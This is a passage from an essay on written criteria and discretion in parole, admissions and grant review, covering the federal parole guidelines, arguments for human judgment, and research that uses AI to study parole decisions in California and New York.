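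Two men might each rob a bank at gunpoint without firing or hurting anyone. The first has a job, a high-school diploma and no previous convictions, so he scores at least 9 and can expect to serve 26 to 36 months. The second has no job, went to prison at sixteen and has broken parole before, so he scores 3 or less and can expect 55 to 65 months. The board had been making men like the second serve about twice as long for the same crime, and once the criteria were written down, anyone could see this and ask whether it was right.

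The score had some predictive value. Hoffman (1975), in *Federal Parole Guidelines*, describes a test of a later nine-item version on 1,581 people released in 1970 whose records the researchers had not used to build it. Over the next two years, 91% of people in the top band and 55% in the bottom band avoided both a new sentence of sixty days or more and a return to prison for violating parole. The sample also included people who had served their full terms, so it largely avoided the selective labels problem. But more than half of the bottom band did well, so the grid kept many men in prison much longer because of what others with similar records had done.

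### Reasons, revisions and results

Examiners could go outside the range, but they had to say why. A supplement to the grid listed possible reasons, such as a series of robberies for a longer term or serious illness for a shorter one. They could also overrule the score if it seemed very different from their own judgment of the man.

Examiners didn't have to give special reasons for staying inside the grid's range, because the grid itself was the reason. Gottfredson and colleagues thought that if examiners had to justify every decision, their justifications would become trivial. By 1975, prisoners who were refused parole got a letter stating their severity rating, score and range. In one of Hoffman's sample letters, the board tells a car thief with a range of 26 to 32 months that he will serve longer because he belonged to a large criminal conspiracy and had recently broken prison rules twice.

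The board could change the grid at any time and planned to review all of it every six months. For example, a high-severity offence with a score of 4 or 5 had a range of 26 to 32 months, three months either side of a median of 29. If the median rose to 31, the researchers would propose a range of 28 to 34, and the board would decide whether to accept it. The board would also look at how often examiners departed from the grid. Too many departures might mean a range was too narrow or examiners were ignoring it, and too few might mean they were applying it without thinking.

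A trial began at five prisons in the north-east in October 1972. In its first four months, 339 of 538 recommendations, or 63%, fell inside the ranges. Half of the other 199 missed by three months or less. The board extended the guidelines to all federal parole decisions at the end of 1973. In the first half of 1975, 83.8% of 5,993 initial decisions counted as inside the ranges.

The later figure overstates how closely the board followed the grid, because it includes cases where the judge's sentence left the board no choice. Gottlieb's similar figures for 1978 to 1980, about 80%, have the same flaw. In the year to September 1980, the sentence determined the outcome in about 27% of cases. In the rest, examiners seem to have departed from the grid roughly a quarter of the time.

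So examiners used the written criteria and kept using their own judgment. It is less clear whether similar prisoners got more similar treatment. The researchers had built the ranges around past medians, so many of the old decisions would also have fallen inside them. Showing an improvement would require comparing the spread of decisions before and after.

Gottlieb, who supervised law students representing prisoners at these hearings, gives reasons for doubt. An examiner averaged twelve hearings a day, heard no witnesses and relied on a report that a probation officer had prepared for the sentencing judge. The prosecutor's account in that report was crucial to the severity rating. Examiners rated what they believed the man had done, even if the prosecutor had dropped the related charges in a plea bargain. Judges and lawyers who disliked this tried to get around the guidelines, and Gottlieb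 thought this friction had hindered efforts to reduce disparity.

Much of the discretion had moved from choosing the sentence to describing the crime. The same could happen with an AI system that follows written criteria. A university might tell it to give three points for "sustained commitment to an activity", but the system would still have to decide whether working twenty hours a week in a family shop counts as an activity.

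### How success helped to end federal parole

Congress approved of the experiment. The U.S. Parole Commission's *History of the Federal Parole System* (2003) explains that a 1976 statute renamed the board the Parole Commission and required it to have explicit guidelines and to give written reasons when it refused parole. In 1984, Congress created a commission to write similar guidelines for judges and abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987. According to the Parole Commission itself, Congress chose sentencing guidelines largely because the parole guidelines had worked.

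Parole had rested on the belief that only a board watching a prisoner over the years could tell when he had reformed, but the grid relied on his crime and history, which were known on the day of sentencing. By 1982, Gottlieb wrote, a prisoner could do little to change his release date except lose it by breaking the rules. A man with a range of 43 to 48 months could earn at most five months off for outstanding work in prison programmes. If a table of such facts could determine most release dates, a judge could use one just as well.

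A supporter of Davis could say that the board had never been very good at detecting reform, and that writing down its criteria exposed this. A critic could reply that the board gave up on judging reform because it was hard to put in a table. Both may be right. Either way, an institution that writes down its criteria should expect people to ask why they still need it.

Many states still have discretionary parole, and the argument continues there. Rhine, Petersilia and Reitz say in *The Future of Parole Release* (2017) that discretionary parole needs improvement or even "reinvention", and they want reformers to address the grounds for release as well as the use of risk scores.

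### Does writing down a habit justify it?

The board's grid turned averages into policy before anyone had defended them. The severity scale was circular, because an offence counted as severe if the board had kept people in prison a long time for it. If the board had been too harsh on drug dealers for two years, examiners who followed the grid would go on being too harsh. Gottfredson and colleagues knew that critics might call their work a "codification of the status quo".

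They replied that the grid only described what the board did, and that people could not sensibly argue about a policy until they could see it. They also distinguished equity, which means treating similar people alike, from justice, which requires more. The grid could help with equity while the argument about justice went on.

In 1978 the Parole Commission invited debate on its written criteria by sending proposed revisions to more than a thousand people and holding hearings in three cities and two prisons, where 69 witnesses testified. The next year it redefined some offences and moved others to different severity levels. By the early 1980s it had also removed education, employment and family plans from the salient factor score, so a man no longer lost points for being unmarried or leaving school early.

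St George's Hospital Medical School also used a program that reproduced past decisions, but it never had an argument of this sort. Its staff could hardly have published a table that deducted points for a foreign surname. Some criteria survive only because nobody has to write them down, which seems to me the best argument for Davis's position.

Publishing the criteria is less effective against proxies. Schooling and employment, for example, can act as proxies for race, so Gottfredson and colleagues were too optimistic in thinking that a board that balanced factors like severity and risk and ignored race was unlikely to be accused of racial bias.

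The six-monthly reviews were also weaker than they look, because once examiners mostly follow a range, their median decision will tend to stay within it, much as a retrained model learns from its own past decisions. The hearings could change the policy because outsiders brought objections to them.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule settles in advance what follows from certain facts, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves more for someone to decide when the case comes up. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they lead to wrong decisions in cases their authors didn't foresee. People can use standards to decide those cases, but two people may apply the same standard differently, and it is hard to prove that either is wrong.

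The parole guidelines combined a rule for ordinary cases with a standard for the rest. When Gottfredson and colleagues helped seven state parole authorities develop their own guidelines, they aimed for models that fitted about 80% of decisions. They thought a worse fit would not describe the policy adequately and a better one might make the policy rigid. With an 80% fit, examiners would expect about one case in five to be an exception, so they would keep looking for exceptions.

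Other attempts to write criteria down have been less careful. Covey's *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law* describes how guidelines and mandatory minimum sentences made American sentencing much more rule-like in the 1980s. Reformers expected less disparity and more justice, but Covey finds it far from clear that they got either. Louisiana, one of the states that adopted parole guidelines in the 1970s, has since let a computed risk score called TIGER bar prisoners from parole. Davis would presumably have objected to these rules as well, since they remove the discretion he wanted to structure.

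An AI system changes the trade-off because it can apply a complicated rule to thousands of files at little cost. An institution can therefore write more exceptions and finer distinctions into the rule than an examiner could remember. But the system will not depart from the rule for a reason its instructions don't allow for, so somebody must read enough files to notice such reasons and have the authority to act on them.

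An institution could give the AI a standard instead, such as "admit students who will contribute to campus life". This standard is written, but it hardly meets Davis's demand. The model has to fill in what counts as contributing, and it may do so in much the same way for every applicant. The university would then have something close to a rule that nobody there had written or approved.

### Whether people would still agree

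A grant panel may fear that writing down its criteria would start an argument. The parole research suggests that this fear is reasonable. In *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making*, Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues describe exercises in which officials chose which facts to look up about a prisoner. The officials did not all agree on which facts mattered most, and different officials sometimes reached the same conclusion from different information.

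The board got around this by agreeing on numbers of months. Its members already agreed closely on how serious crimes were, and they could accept 26 to 36 months for an armed robber without settling whether the purpose was to punish him or to protect the public. A grant panel could agree to give first-time applicants a certain advantage without agreeing why. This works less well if the panel has nothing like months to bargain over, or if its members like the vagueness because each thinks it favours their own side.

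An admissions office could follow the board's method quite closely. For one season, its readers would rate each file for grades, courses, activities and essays while making decisions as usual. A researcher would then work out how much each rating counted. Suppose the readers learn that an empty activities list hurts an applicant as much as losing a whole grade in every subject. They would have to decide whether they want that for an applicant who works in her family's shop. If they don't, they can count paid work as an activity, vote on the new criteria and give those to an AI system. The model of the office's past decisions would serve as a first draft for people to correct. The office may have to write down its criteria anyway, since the federal government is pressing universities to publish them.

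The draft might be poor, since an essay is harder to put into a table than a crime and a criminal record. In Gong and colleagues' study of research ideas, general models given written criteria did much worse than the best model trained on past publications. Better-written criteria might close some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Davis's followers would accept the loss in exchange for a standard that people can read and challenge. If an institution won't accept it, they would advise leaving that part of the decision to people, who can at least answer questions about it.

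## The case for leaving the judgment to people

Davis's followers would leave to people whatever part of a decision an institution can't put into words. Others would leave people the whole decision, and would keep the criteria unwritten even where they could be written. They argue that people who disagree about principles can often agree about a case, and may lose that agreement if they have to write the principle down. They add that some rankings do harm when officials announce them, that no list of criteria covers every case, and that exceptions should be handled by someone who might one day be in the applicant's position. Some of these premises are much stronger than others.

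### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on principles

The grant panel that funded a study of soil bacteria for three different reasons had reached an "incompletely theorized agreement." *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) uses this term for cases where people agree on an outcome, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, but leave the deeper theory open.

Sunstein thought this suited courts especially well. Judges have many cases and little time, they must keep working together, and they show one another respect by not attacking a colleague's deepest commitments unless the case requires it. Much of this is also true of a grant panel. He also quoted Stephen Breyer on why the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for federal judges relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. "We couldn't," Breyer said, because there were good arguments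 for opposite conclusions.

But Sunstein's argument supports much less silence than many institutions practise. The judges he describes almost always give a reason, though a narrow one. A panel that did the same would tell an applicant that it doubted she could recruit enough patients, and would keep quiet only about whether science should serve health or curiosity.

The argument also doesn't obviously favour people over machines, since a model trained on the panel's decisions doesn't need a theory either. People have an advantage when they disagree about a new case. Sunstein's judges then look for a slightly more general principle, and go no further than they must. A model trained only on settled cases will score the new one like any other, so the panel may never find out that its members would have disagreed.

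### Rankings that do harm when officials announce them

*Tragic Choices*, by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, is about scarce goods whose allocation tests a society's values. Most of its examples come from medical technology (Kirkus Reviews, 1978). A society may hold that every life is priceless and still have only ten dialysis machines for fifty patients, so forty will die whatever it does. If it also publishes a ranking that puts a mother of three above a single man, its officials have declared that his life was worth less. Calabresi and Bobbitt saw avoiding such declarations as one attraction of bodies like juries, which decide case by case and give no reasons.

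Seattle had a committee of this kind in the early 1960s. Its seven anonymous members, most of them not doctors, chose which kidney patients would get dialysis, without giving any factor a fixed weight. In 1962 *Life* magazine reported that they had considered income, marital status and church work, among other things. The committee had already been using these criteria when outsiders could not object because they did not know about them, though a defender of silence can point to how ugly the ranking looked in print. Ten years later Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it, and the publicity probably helped. This might not have surprised Calabresi and Bobbitt, who counted honesty among the values at stake and expected societies to move from one method to another as the drawbacks of each became plain.

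The harm is smaller when the scarce good is a college place. A college that announces a preference for oboists causes little offense. Parole is closer to the dialysis case, because a published scale has to assign a number of years to each kind of crime. Yet the federal parole board published such a scale, and people argued about the numbers without obviously coming to value victims' lives less.

### A case with no precedent

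Aristotle thought that when a case arises that the lawmaker didn't foresee, a fair judge decides as the lawmaker would have done if he had been there. He compared such judgment to the soft lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. Sunstein says in his second lecture that officials should do some of the lawmaking when they apply the law.

The law professor Aziz Huq is mostly a critic of this position, but he gives a technical reason for it in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Someone has to specify fully what a supervised model should predict before training it, whereas a human decision-maker can start with a partly open goal and fill it in as cases arrive.

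Suppose a man comes before the California parole board with eleven rule violations in two years, all for refusing to change cells. He tells the commissioner that his cellmate had gone deaf and was losing his sight, and that they had worked out a way to spell words into the palm. Nobody else on the wing could talk to the cellmate. No earlier transcript contains anything like this.

The commissioner can ask why he never applied for permission to stay. She can adjourn and get a statement from an officer on the wing. The violations would usually suggest a man who won't live by rules, but she may conclude that in his case they show he will make a sacrifice for someone else. Or she may conclude that he still decides for himself which rules apply to him, which was the board's original worry. Either way, she has to work out what the violations mean, because no past decision settles it.

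An imitation model trained on coded records would predict a refusal based on his eleven recent violations. That may be a poor forecast for him, even if it is a good one for most men with eleven violations. An outcome model would give him the rearrest rate of released men with similar records, although none of them broke the rules for his reason. A prompted model given only a summary of his file would probably count the violations as misconduct, since its instructions list misconduct as a factor.

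Current language models change this answer considerably. One could read all 150 pages of the transcript, and it would very probably identify the story, connect it to the violations and set out both interpretations. The board could also let it question the man about permission. Huq wrote that there was no reason to think machine learning could effectively make decisions with an ethical element "now, or, indeed, any time in the foreseeable future", but he had in mind tools that learn to predict a chosen result from past data. Defenders of human judgment can no longer rely on the claim that only a person can recognize an exception.

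Those who favor leaving the judgment to people can still argue that a model can't recognize an exception unless someone gives it the relevant facts. *A quality of mercy is not trained* (2025), a study of a healthcare AI project, found that early choices about what to represent in the system excluded important ethical parts of practical discretion. Similarly, if a prison sends the model only a code for "refused cell move" and nobody holds a hearing, the model has no information that could identify the case as an exception.

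Recognizing an exception also differs from having the authority to make one. If the board tells the model to depart from the fifteen factors whenever it identifies a good reason, the board has given it the discretion. Defenders of human judgment think the discretion should stay with a person who answers to the public for the result, and that argument doesn't depend on how well the model recognizes exceptions.

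### Mercy

A person who asks for mercy may not be able to argue, as the man with the deaf cellmate can, that the usual rule doesn't fit their case. In a lecture summarized in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez said that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. He therefore expects mercy to be far harder to automate than justice. Writing after the arrival of generative AI, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that nobody could automate it even in principle.

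Philosophers have long disputed whether judges should show mercy. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, notes that Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard" and thought mercy towards offenders was nearly always a grave injustice. Bentham and Hegel were broadly as sceptical. Tasioulas has defended a strong role for equity and mercy in the courts.

If nobody can fully explain why one man received mercy and the next did not, an outsider can't distinguish mercy from favouritism. California's statute also requires the board to consider danger, so a commissioner who released a dangerous man out of pity would be breaking the law. An admissions officer has more freedom, but when places are limited, each one she gives out of mercy takes a place from another applicant, whom she may never think about.

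### A judge who could be in the same position

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer a different reason for leaving judgment to people. They think it matters whether those who judge could face the same kind of judgment. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that another jury could one day try her. This makes her see that she could have been in the defendant's place. It also makes the verdict an act of self-rule, because citizens are applying to one another a power that any of them might face. By this test, the legal system will not be ready for AI judges until AI systems can also be defendants.

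Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would leave some decisions to people even if machines produced better results in every measurable way, so progress in AI doesn't weaken their argument.

The argument fits some of the four institutions better than others, though. It fits grant review best, because many reviewers send proposals to the same funders. A hiring manager may be looking for work next year. Admissions readers once applied to college but are unlikely to do so again, and a parole commissioner will almost certainly never come before a parole board herself. A board that took the argument seriously might appoint some people who had served long sentences.

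Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the ability to swap places serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. If its purpose is to make judges careful, for example, people could test an AI system for care. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that removing officials' discretion can make people freer and more equal, because they are no longer under another person's power. That idea is attractive to anyone who has waited for a manager to decide whether he is "a better fit", but someone still chooses the model and writes its instructions, and that person may have power over every applicant at once.

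### How much human judges disagree

The case for a human decision is weaker if the result depends heavily on which human makes it. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews, in which reviewers scored 28,573 applications to four Norwegian research funders from 1 to 7. The study estimated how much of the variation in scores reflected differences between applications rather than between reviewers or circumstances.

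For a single review, the share ranged from 18% at one funder to 29% at another. Averaging several reviews helps, by a standard formula:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

At the Foundation Dam, which funds health projects, a single review had a reliability of 0.18. Each application had about 4.6 reviews, and the average of those reviews had a reliability of 0.50. Researchers commonly call 0.75 "good". To reach it, the foundation would need 14 reviewers for every application, and even the funder with the most reliable reviews would need eight.

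The reviewers were less erratic than these figures make them look. On average, a score was only 0.57 points from the mean for its application, but most applications got fairly similar scores, so small disagreements could change their order. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts judging proposals for European Union research grants, and suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. Reviewers who agree closely can still be little help in choosing among proposals when nearly all of them are good.

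Defenders of human judgment reply that some disagreement is useful. Hesselberg and colleagues accept this, and note that reviewers who agree very closely may be too alike to catch what the others miss. In their data, reviewers the funder had picked for their expertise disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement. Stable habits, such as consistent harshness, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing harsh reviewers would achieve little. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to bring only small improvements, which is a difficulty for Davis's followers too.

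But the usefulness of disagreement is a reason to use many reviewers, not to let one manager choose alone. Some of the variation also has nothing to do with insight. According to Tasioulas, Sunstein himself now argues that algorithms can reduce both bias and "noise", meaning unwanted variation such as a judge being harsher after his football team loses.

Simon (2026), in *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion*, grants that judges' identities, experiences and values can affect their discretionary decisions, and that robots might treat similar cases more consistently. He still thinks the gain "would not be worth the price", because the law would lose procedural justice, gradual development and equitable problem-solving. He is writing about trial judges, who work in public and whom higher courts can correct. A hiring manager with unwritten criteria provides much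 less benefit to offset the inconsistency.

### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Some defenders want to give the people being judged a right to a human decision. Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation already contains a version of this right, restricting significant decisions made solely by automated means. Huq examined four possible grounds for such a right and rejected them all.

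Accuracy is a poor reason to leave the judgment to people, because they often make more mistakes than AI does. Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after residents objected, and the people who took over the task found far fewer.

A second argument is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and hearing the reasons. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious official looked into it. He thinks the important question is whether the system was flawed, since human review of each case could easily add more errors than it removed. He would rather have experts test and repair the system for everyone.

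The third ground is that the state should act on reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq answers that officials often give no reasons, as when a judge rejects an objection to evidence, and that a model's designers have reasons for what they build into it. He also sees no obvious objection to using group statistics for predictions, though he is more hesitant about officials using them to decide whether someone did something in the past.

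Human decisions may also have wider benefits, such as keeping the law's criteria open to revision. Huq accepts that this can be valuable, but says that other parts of an institution might achieve it, and that an individual right to a human decision is a clumsy way to secure it. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that reasoning from people's flaws overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in making decisions about humans. Still, the right to a human decision has lost support even among people who share its aims. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that Europe's version has failed in all its purposes, including accuracy and dignity, and calls for the law to foster human agency by other means.

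Defenders of human judgment can accept most of this, because an institution may keep people in charge even if no one has a right to a human decision. Huq also limits his argument to decisions with plenty of past data and a measurable result to predict, which a university lacks if it is still working out what sort of class it wants. But its admissions readers would have to do the judging themselves, not just sign what an AI has drafted. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft unemployment rulings and a human referee to sign them, cutting a three-hour process to five minutes.

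## The case for using AI only to study human decisions

An institution can leave every decision to people and still use AI to check afterwards how they decided. Bell and colleagues call their method for this the Recon Approach.

Bell came to the idea partly through representing prisoners. The University of Oregon's *UO law prof on quest to root out injustices in parole decisions* describes her client Larry Rosser, who at sixteen killed a woman who had abused him for years. California's parole board refused him twice, citing the abuse as part of an "unstable social history", though in other cases it had treated similar facts as a reason for release. It released him after his third hearing, when he had spent 23 years in prison. Someone who had read hundreds of transcripts might have noticed the inconsistency sooner.

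Bell and colleagues think that a person facing punishment should be heard by another person, though they don't ask anyone to stop building tools that predict reoffending. They quote a man on probation who complained, "I can't explain my situation to a computer". They also dispute the common argument that human judgment should be replaced because algorithms improve every year while people stay much the same. They say people might improve quickly too if someone showed them the patterns in their own decisions, but admit that nobody yet knows how much.

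### How the Recon Approach works

The team obtained 35,105 transcripts of California parole hearings from between 2007 and 2019. The first step was to turn each transcript into a spreadsheet row by answering about fifty questions, such as which programmes the prisoner completed and when he last broke a prison rule. Research assistants needed forty minutes per transcript, so doing them all by hand would have taken more than 23,000 hours. The assistants answered the questions for a sample, and the team trained language models to do the rest.

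The models of the time could read only about a thousand words at once. *Project Recon* (Hong, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, describes a way round this. Experts wrote keyword rules to find the relevant passages, and a model read only those. On one test, the method correctly identified the prisoner's level of education in 89 of 106 cases. In one of the errors, the rules missed a man's statement that he had left school one credit short of graduating, and the model recorded him as having finished high school. Current models can read a whole transcript, which makes finding the relevant information much easier.

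Bell and colleagues considered asking commissioners to fill in a form after each hearing, but thought the commissioners would be unreliable at reporting their own conduct. The software found a commissioner who had called a prisoner a "smart ass", which a commissioner is unlikely to report on a form.

Next, researchers model how the extracted factors affect decisions. Bell and colleagues built two decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, from the same sample of hearings. One tree first split the cases by whether a psychologist had rated the prisoner a low risk, and the other by whether he had broken a prison rule in the past five years. Both predicted the board's decisions about equally well, so the researchers couldn't tell from accuracy alone which tree better described how commissioners decide.

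The software then compares each case with the cases most like it on the chosen factors. Suppose the board releases 90% of prisoners who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 programmes and broken no rules for five years. The software would flag the other 10%.

Finally, a person reviews the flagged cases. This could be someone in the board's own review unit or the Governor's office, or a lawyer looking for cases to appeal. A refusal doesn't become final for 120 days, which leaves time for this review. The reviewer may well decide that an unusual refusal was right because the case itself was unusual. The review would matter most for refusals, because the Governor's office already reviews every decision to release.

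Bell and colleagues insist that researchers look for overall patterns as well as flag individual cases. If being Black lowered a prisoner's chances of release, the refusal of a Black prisoner would look normal, and the software would be less likely to flag it. Reviewers would then reverse fewer such refusals, and the software would learn to flag even fewer. Researchers who knew about the pattern could use the software to check whether the board would probably have released the same man if he were not Black.

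The team had not finished the flagging tool when it described the approach in 2021, and Hong's thesis still treated the tool as future work. The evidence so far is therefore about finding patterns and doesn't show whether a second look at flagged decisions corrects mistakes.

### What mattered in California

Hong analysed 34,993 hearings with known outcomes. Given one prisoner who won parole and one who didn't, her model ranked them correctly 82% of the time. A model that used only the prison department's own data and the transcripts' title pages did so 73% of the time. The table shows how some factors changed the odds of parole when she held the others constant. For a prisoner with a 20% chance, doubling the odds would raise that chance to 33%.

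| Factor | Odds of parole multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Psychologist's risk rating "high" instead of "low" | 0.05 |
| Psychologist's risk rating "moderate" instead of "low" | 0.23 |
| Victim or victim's representative attends | 0.42 |
| Prosecutor attends | 0.69 |
| Prisoner has hired a private lawyer | 2.11 |
| Lenient commissioner instead of a strict one | 2.8 |
| Confirmed job offer | 1.38 |
| Each extra year since last breaking a prison rule | 1.02 |

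A strict commissioner, at the 10th percentile, had granted parole in about 5% of earlier hearings, and a lenient one, at the 90th, in about 34%. By Hong's estimate, a man with a one-in-five chance of parole before the strict commissioner would have about a two-in-five chance before the lenient one. He would need more than fifty years of good behaviour to improve his odds as much. An imitation model trained on all these decisions could blend the two commissioners' standards into one, and nobody would find out how much they had differed.

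The results on race are harder to interpret. With other factors held constant, Black prisoners' odds of parole were 0.95 times those of white prisoners, a difference small enough to be chance. But ethnicity also predicted the psychologist's risk rating, which was the strongest predictor of parole. If race affects the rating, holding the rating constant hides some of the effect of race. *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021), a study of more than seven hundred California hearings, also points to the role of professional evaluations. Hong says that her analysis shows what predicts parole, not what causes it.

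### Could New York have released more people?

Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, used a model of rearrest to evaluate New York's parole board. They built the model with data on the 4,168 men the board released on parole between 2012 and 2015. It used 91 variables, including age, sentence, prison and criminal record, to predict whether police would arrest each man within three years, either for any offense or for a violent felony. They then applied the model to the men the board had refused. The released and refused men had a similar spread of predicted risk.

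Next they ranked everyone by risk and calculated how many people the board could have released, starting with the safest, before the arrest rate rose above that of the men it did release. The board was releasing about 20%, and could have released 80% if the predictions were right.

But the selective labels problem applies here too, since commissioners might have refused the other men because of some danger that didn't appear in the data. Laqueur and Copus looked for signs of this in three places:

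- **Second hearings.** They studied 3,642 men who had another hearing after a refusal. Judging by the data from their first hearings, these men had an average 20% chance of release, and the board released 24% of them the second time. If it had strong hidden reasons for refusing them, the figure should have been lower.
- **Men who served their full terms.** The state had to release 6,784 of the refused men when their sentences ran out, typically about nine months after their last hearing. The model predicted that 9% would be arrested for a violent felony, and the true figure was 11.7%. Its predictions for arrests of any kind were accurate.
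- **A more lenient year.** In 2017 the board released 31% of the people it considered, presumably including some it would have refused earlier. The model predicted that 15% would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the extra releases accounted for the whole gap, those men were about 50% riskier than predicted.

To be safe, Laqueur and Copus repeated the calculation assuming that every man the board refused was twice as risky as the model predicted. The board could still have released 49%, more than twice as many as it did, without raising either arrest rate. Or it could have released the same number of people and roughly halved both rates. It could also have eliminated racial disparities in release while keeping almost all of these gains.

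The check on men who served their full terms can't cover men serving life, whose sentences never run out. Still, the doubling is large enough to allow for a lot of error, and I find the main result convincing as a statement about arrests.

Whether the estimate shows that the board did badly depends on what parole is for. The estimate assumes that the aim is to release people who are unlikely to be arrested again. New York's law also required the board to consider whether a release would make the crime seem less serious and so undermine respect for the law. Only about 1% of the men released after serving time for second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those released after third-degree burglary. Laqueur and Copus suspect that the board wanted to punish shocking crimes further, or feared the headlines if a murderer killed again. The law arguably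 allowed the first motive, but hardly the second.

Laqueur and Copus reply that even people who believe in retribution care about risk. They add that if the law allows other aims, their figures measure the losses caused by the law as well as by the board. This seems fair. The board could defend those losses, but it would have to say what it was getting in return.

Their result makes it harder to argue that AI should be used only for study. If a model can rank prisoners by risk so much better than the board, why shouldn't it choose whom to release? Laqueur and Copus take no position on that, but they do ask whether the parole system is worth keeping, since they estimate that releasing everyone would have raised the three-year arrest rate only from 31% to 35%. The best defense of human judgment is that the model can't determine how much punishment a murder deserves. That defense would fail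 if the board's only job were to assess risk.

### A criterion that nobody had named

Unlike the parole researchers, who started with factors they already suspected were important, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for factors that nobody had thought of. They studied judges in a North Carolina county who decided which defendants to jail before trial, and gave an algorithm only the pixels of each defendant's mug shot. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the variation that a model could predict in the judges' decisions.

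*Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the photograph still predicted decisions after the researchers controlled for race, skin colour and the facial features psychologists had already studied. People who guessed from the photographs whom the judges would jail did significantly worse than the algorithm.

The algorithm's predictions depended on facial features that the researchers couldn't at first identify. To find out what they were, the researchers generated artificial faces, altered them to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, and asked people to describe the difference. According to Bocconi University, more than 30% of participants described one feature as being "well groomed", which made jail less likely. Another feature was having a heavy face. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that experts did not already know about these features, even tacitly.

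This finding is the most striking evidence for using AI to study decisions. A judge can't write down a criterion that she doesn't know she is using, but researchers can find it and ask her whether she wants to keep it. An imitation model that saw the photographs might have kept using it. But the finding doesn't prove that judges were reacting to grooming itself. A tidy defendant may be more likely to have a steady job or to have been sober when arrested, and the judge might have learned that from the file.

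### When a description becomes the standard

In the 1970s, the federal parole board's table of its past decisions became its policy. An AI study of past decisions could become policy in a similar way. If reviewers mostly see cases that differ from the usual pattern, they may come to treat that pattern as correct.

Reviewers may also never see the cases that most need attention. If the commissioner denied parole to the man who had eleven rule violations and had refused to leave his deaf cellmate, the software wouldn't flag his case, because the board usually denies parole to men with eleven recent violations. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their tools can't detect a factor nobody has specified, and that feedback from reviewers will favour factors that affect many cases over those that affect a few.

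They propose periodically asking commissioners, prisoners, lawyers and legislators which factors to include. They would publish the list, along with the factors they rejected and why. They would also send reviewers some randomly chosen cases, and adjust the software if reviewers reversed more of those than of the flagged cases. A random draw might at least include the man with the deaf cellmate. But this test counts only the decisions reviewers are willing to reverse, so it won't reveal a prejudice reviewers share with the commissioners.

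### Whether anyone acts on the findings

A board could also ignore the flagged cases. Bell and colleagues accept that one board might reverse thousands of refusals while another reverses a handful and boasts about its advanced technology. They say their tools can only provide opportunities, and that what people do with them is a political matter.

History suggests that such findings can matter, but slowly. The legal scholar David Baldus and others showed that American courts were more likely to impose a death sentence when the victim was white. In 1987 the Supreme Court acknowledged the disparity but held that it did not prove a constitutional violation. The research still led to decades of lawsuits and new state laws. In New York, the parole board's release rate more than doubled between 2015 and 2018. Laqueur and Copus mention newspaper reports on racial disparities and the governor's appointment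 of six new commissioners as possible reasons.

Prisoners could use this kind of analysis themselves. In *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026), participants imagined an app that would store a prisoner's certificates and sort his achievements into the categories the board uses. Commissioners who refused him would then have to explain more clearly why that evidence wasn't enough.

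### Getting the records

An institution has good reason to refuse to be studied, since the results may become evidence against it. The California team first asked for data on prisoners' race in September 2018, and the prison department said the data were exempt from the state's public records law. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented the researchers, the head of the parole board declined to support the project because Bell, a member of the team, had published research critical of the parole process. An official suggested replacing Bell with the board's own chief lawyer, and the team refused.

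EFF sued in June 2020. The department argued that it was protecting prisoners' privacy, but the judge found "a weighty public interest in disclosure" and ordered it to hand over the data. The department complied without appealing.

Bell and colleagues think they would probably have lost in Georgia, where the law classifies the parole board's information as "confidential state secrets". They want stronger public records laws and independent state commissions to collect data, and they encourage researchers to publicize refusals. These remedies suit public bodies, but a private employer can usually withhold its hiring files, and its lawyers may advise against even an internal study in case a court later orders the company to disclose it. Some of the institutions that explain their decisions least will therefore be the hardest for outsiders to study.

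### What a transcript leaves out

Even a complete set of transcripts contains only what people said aloud. Laqueur and Venancio, in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, note that commissioners hold their final deliberations in private. The explanations they give may not reflect their actual reasons. Dalke and McConnell, in *The Language of Punishment*, studied 11,704 hearings from around the time of a 2008 ballot measure that made prisoners wait longer for another hearing after being refused parole. Once the measure passed, the average wait doubled, and commissioners took longer to deliberate but gave shorter explanations with less moral language.

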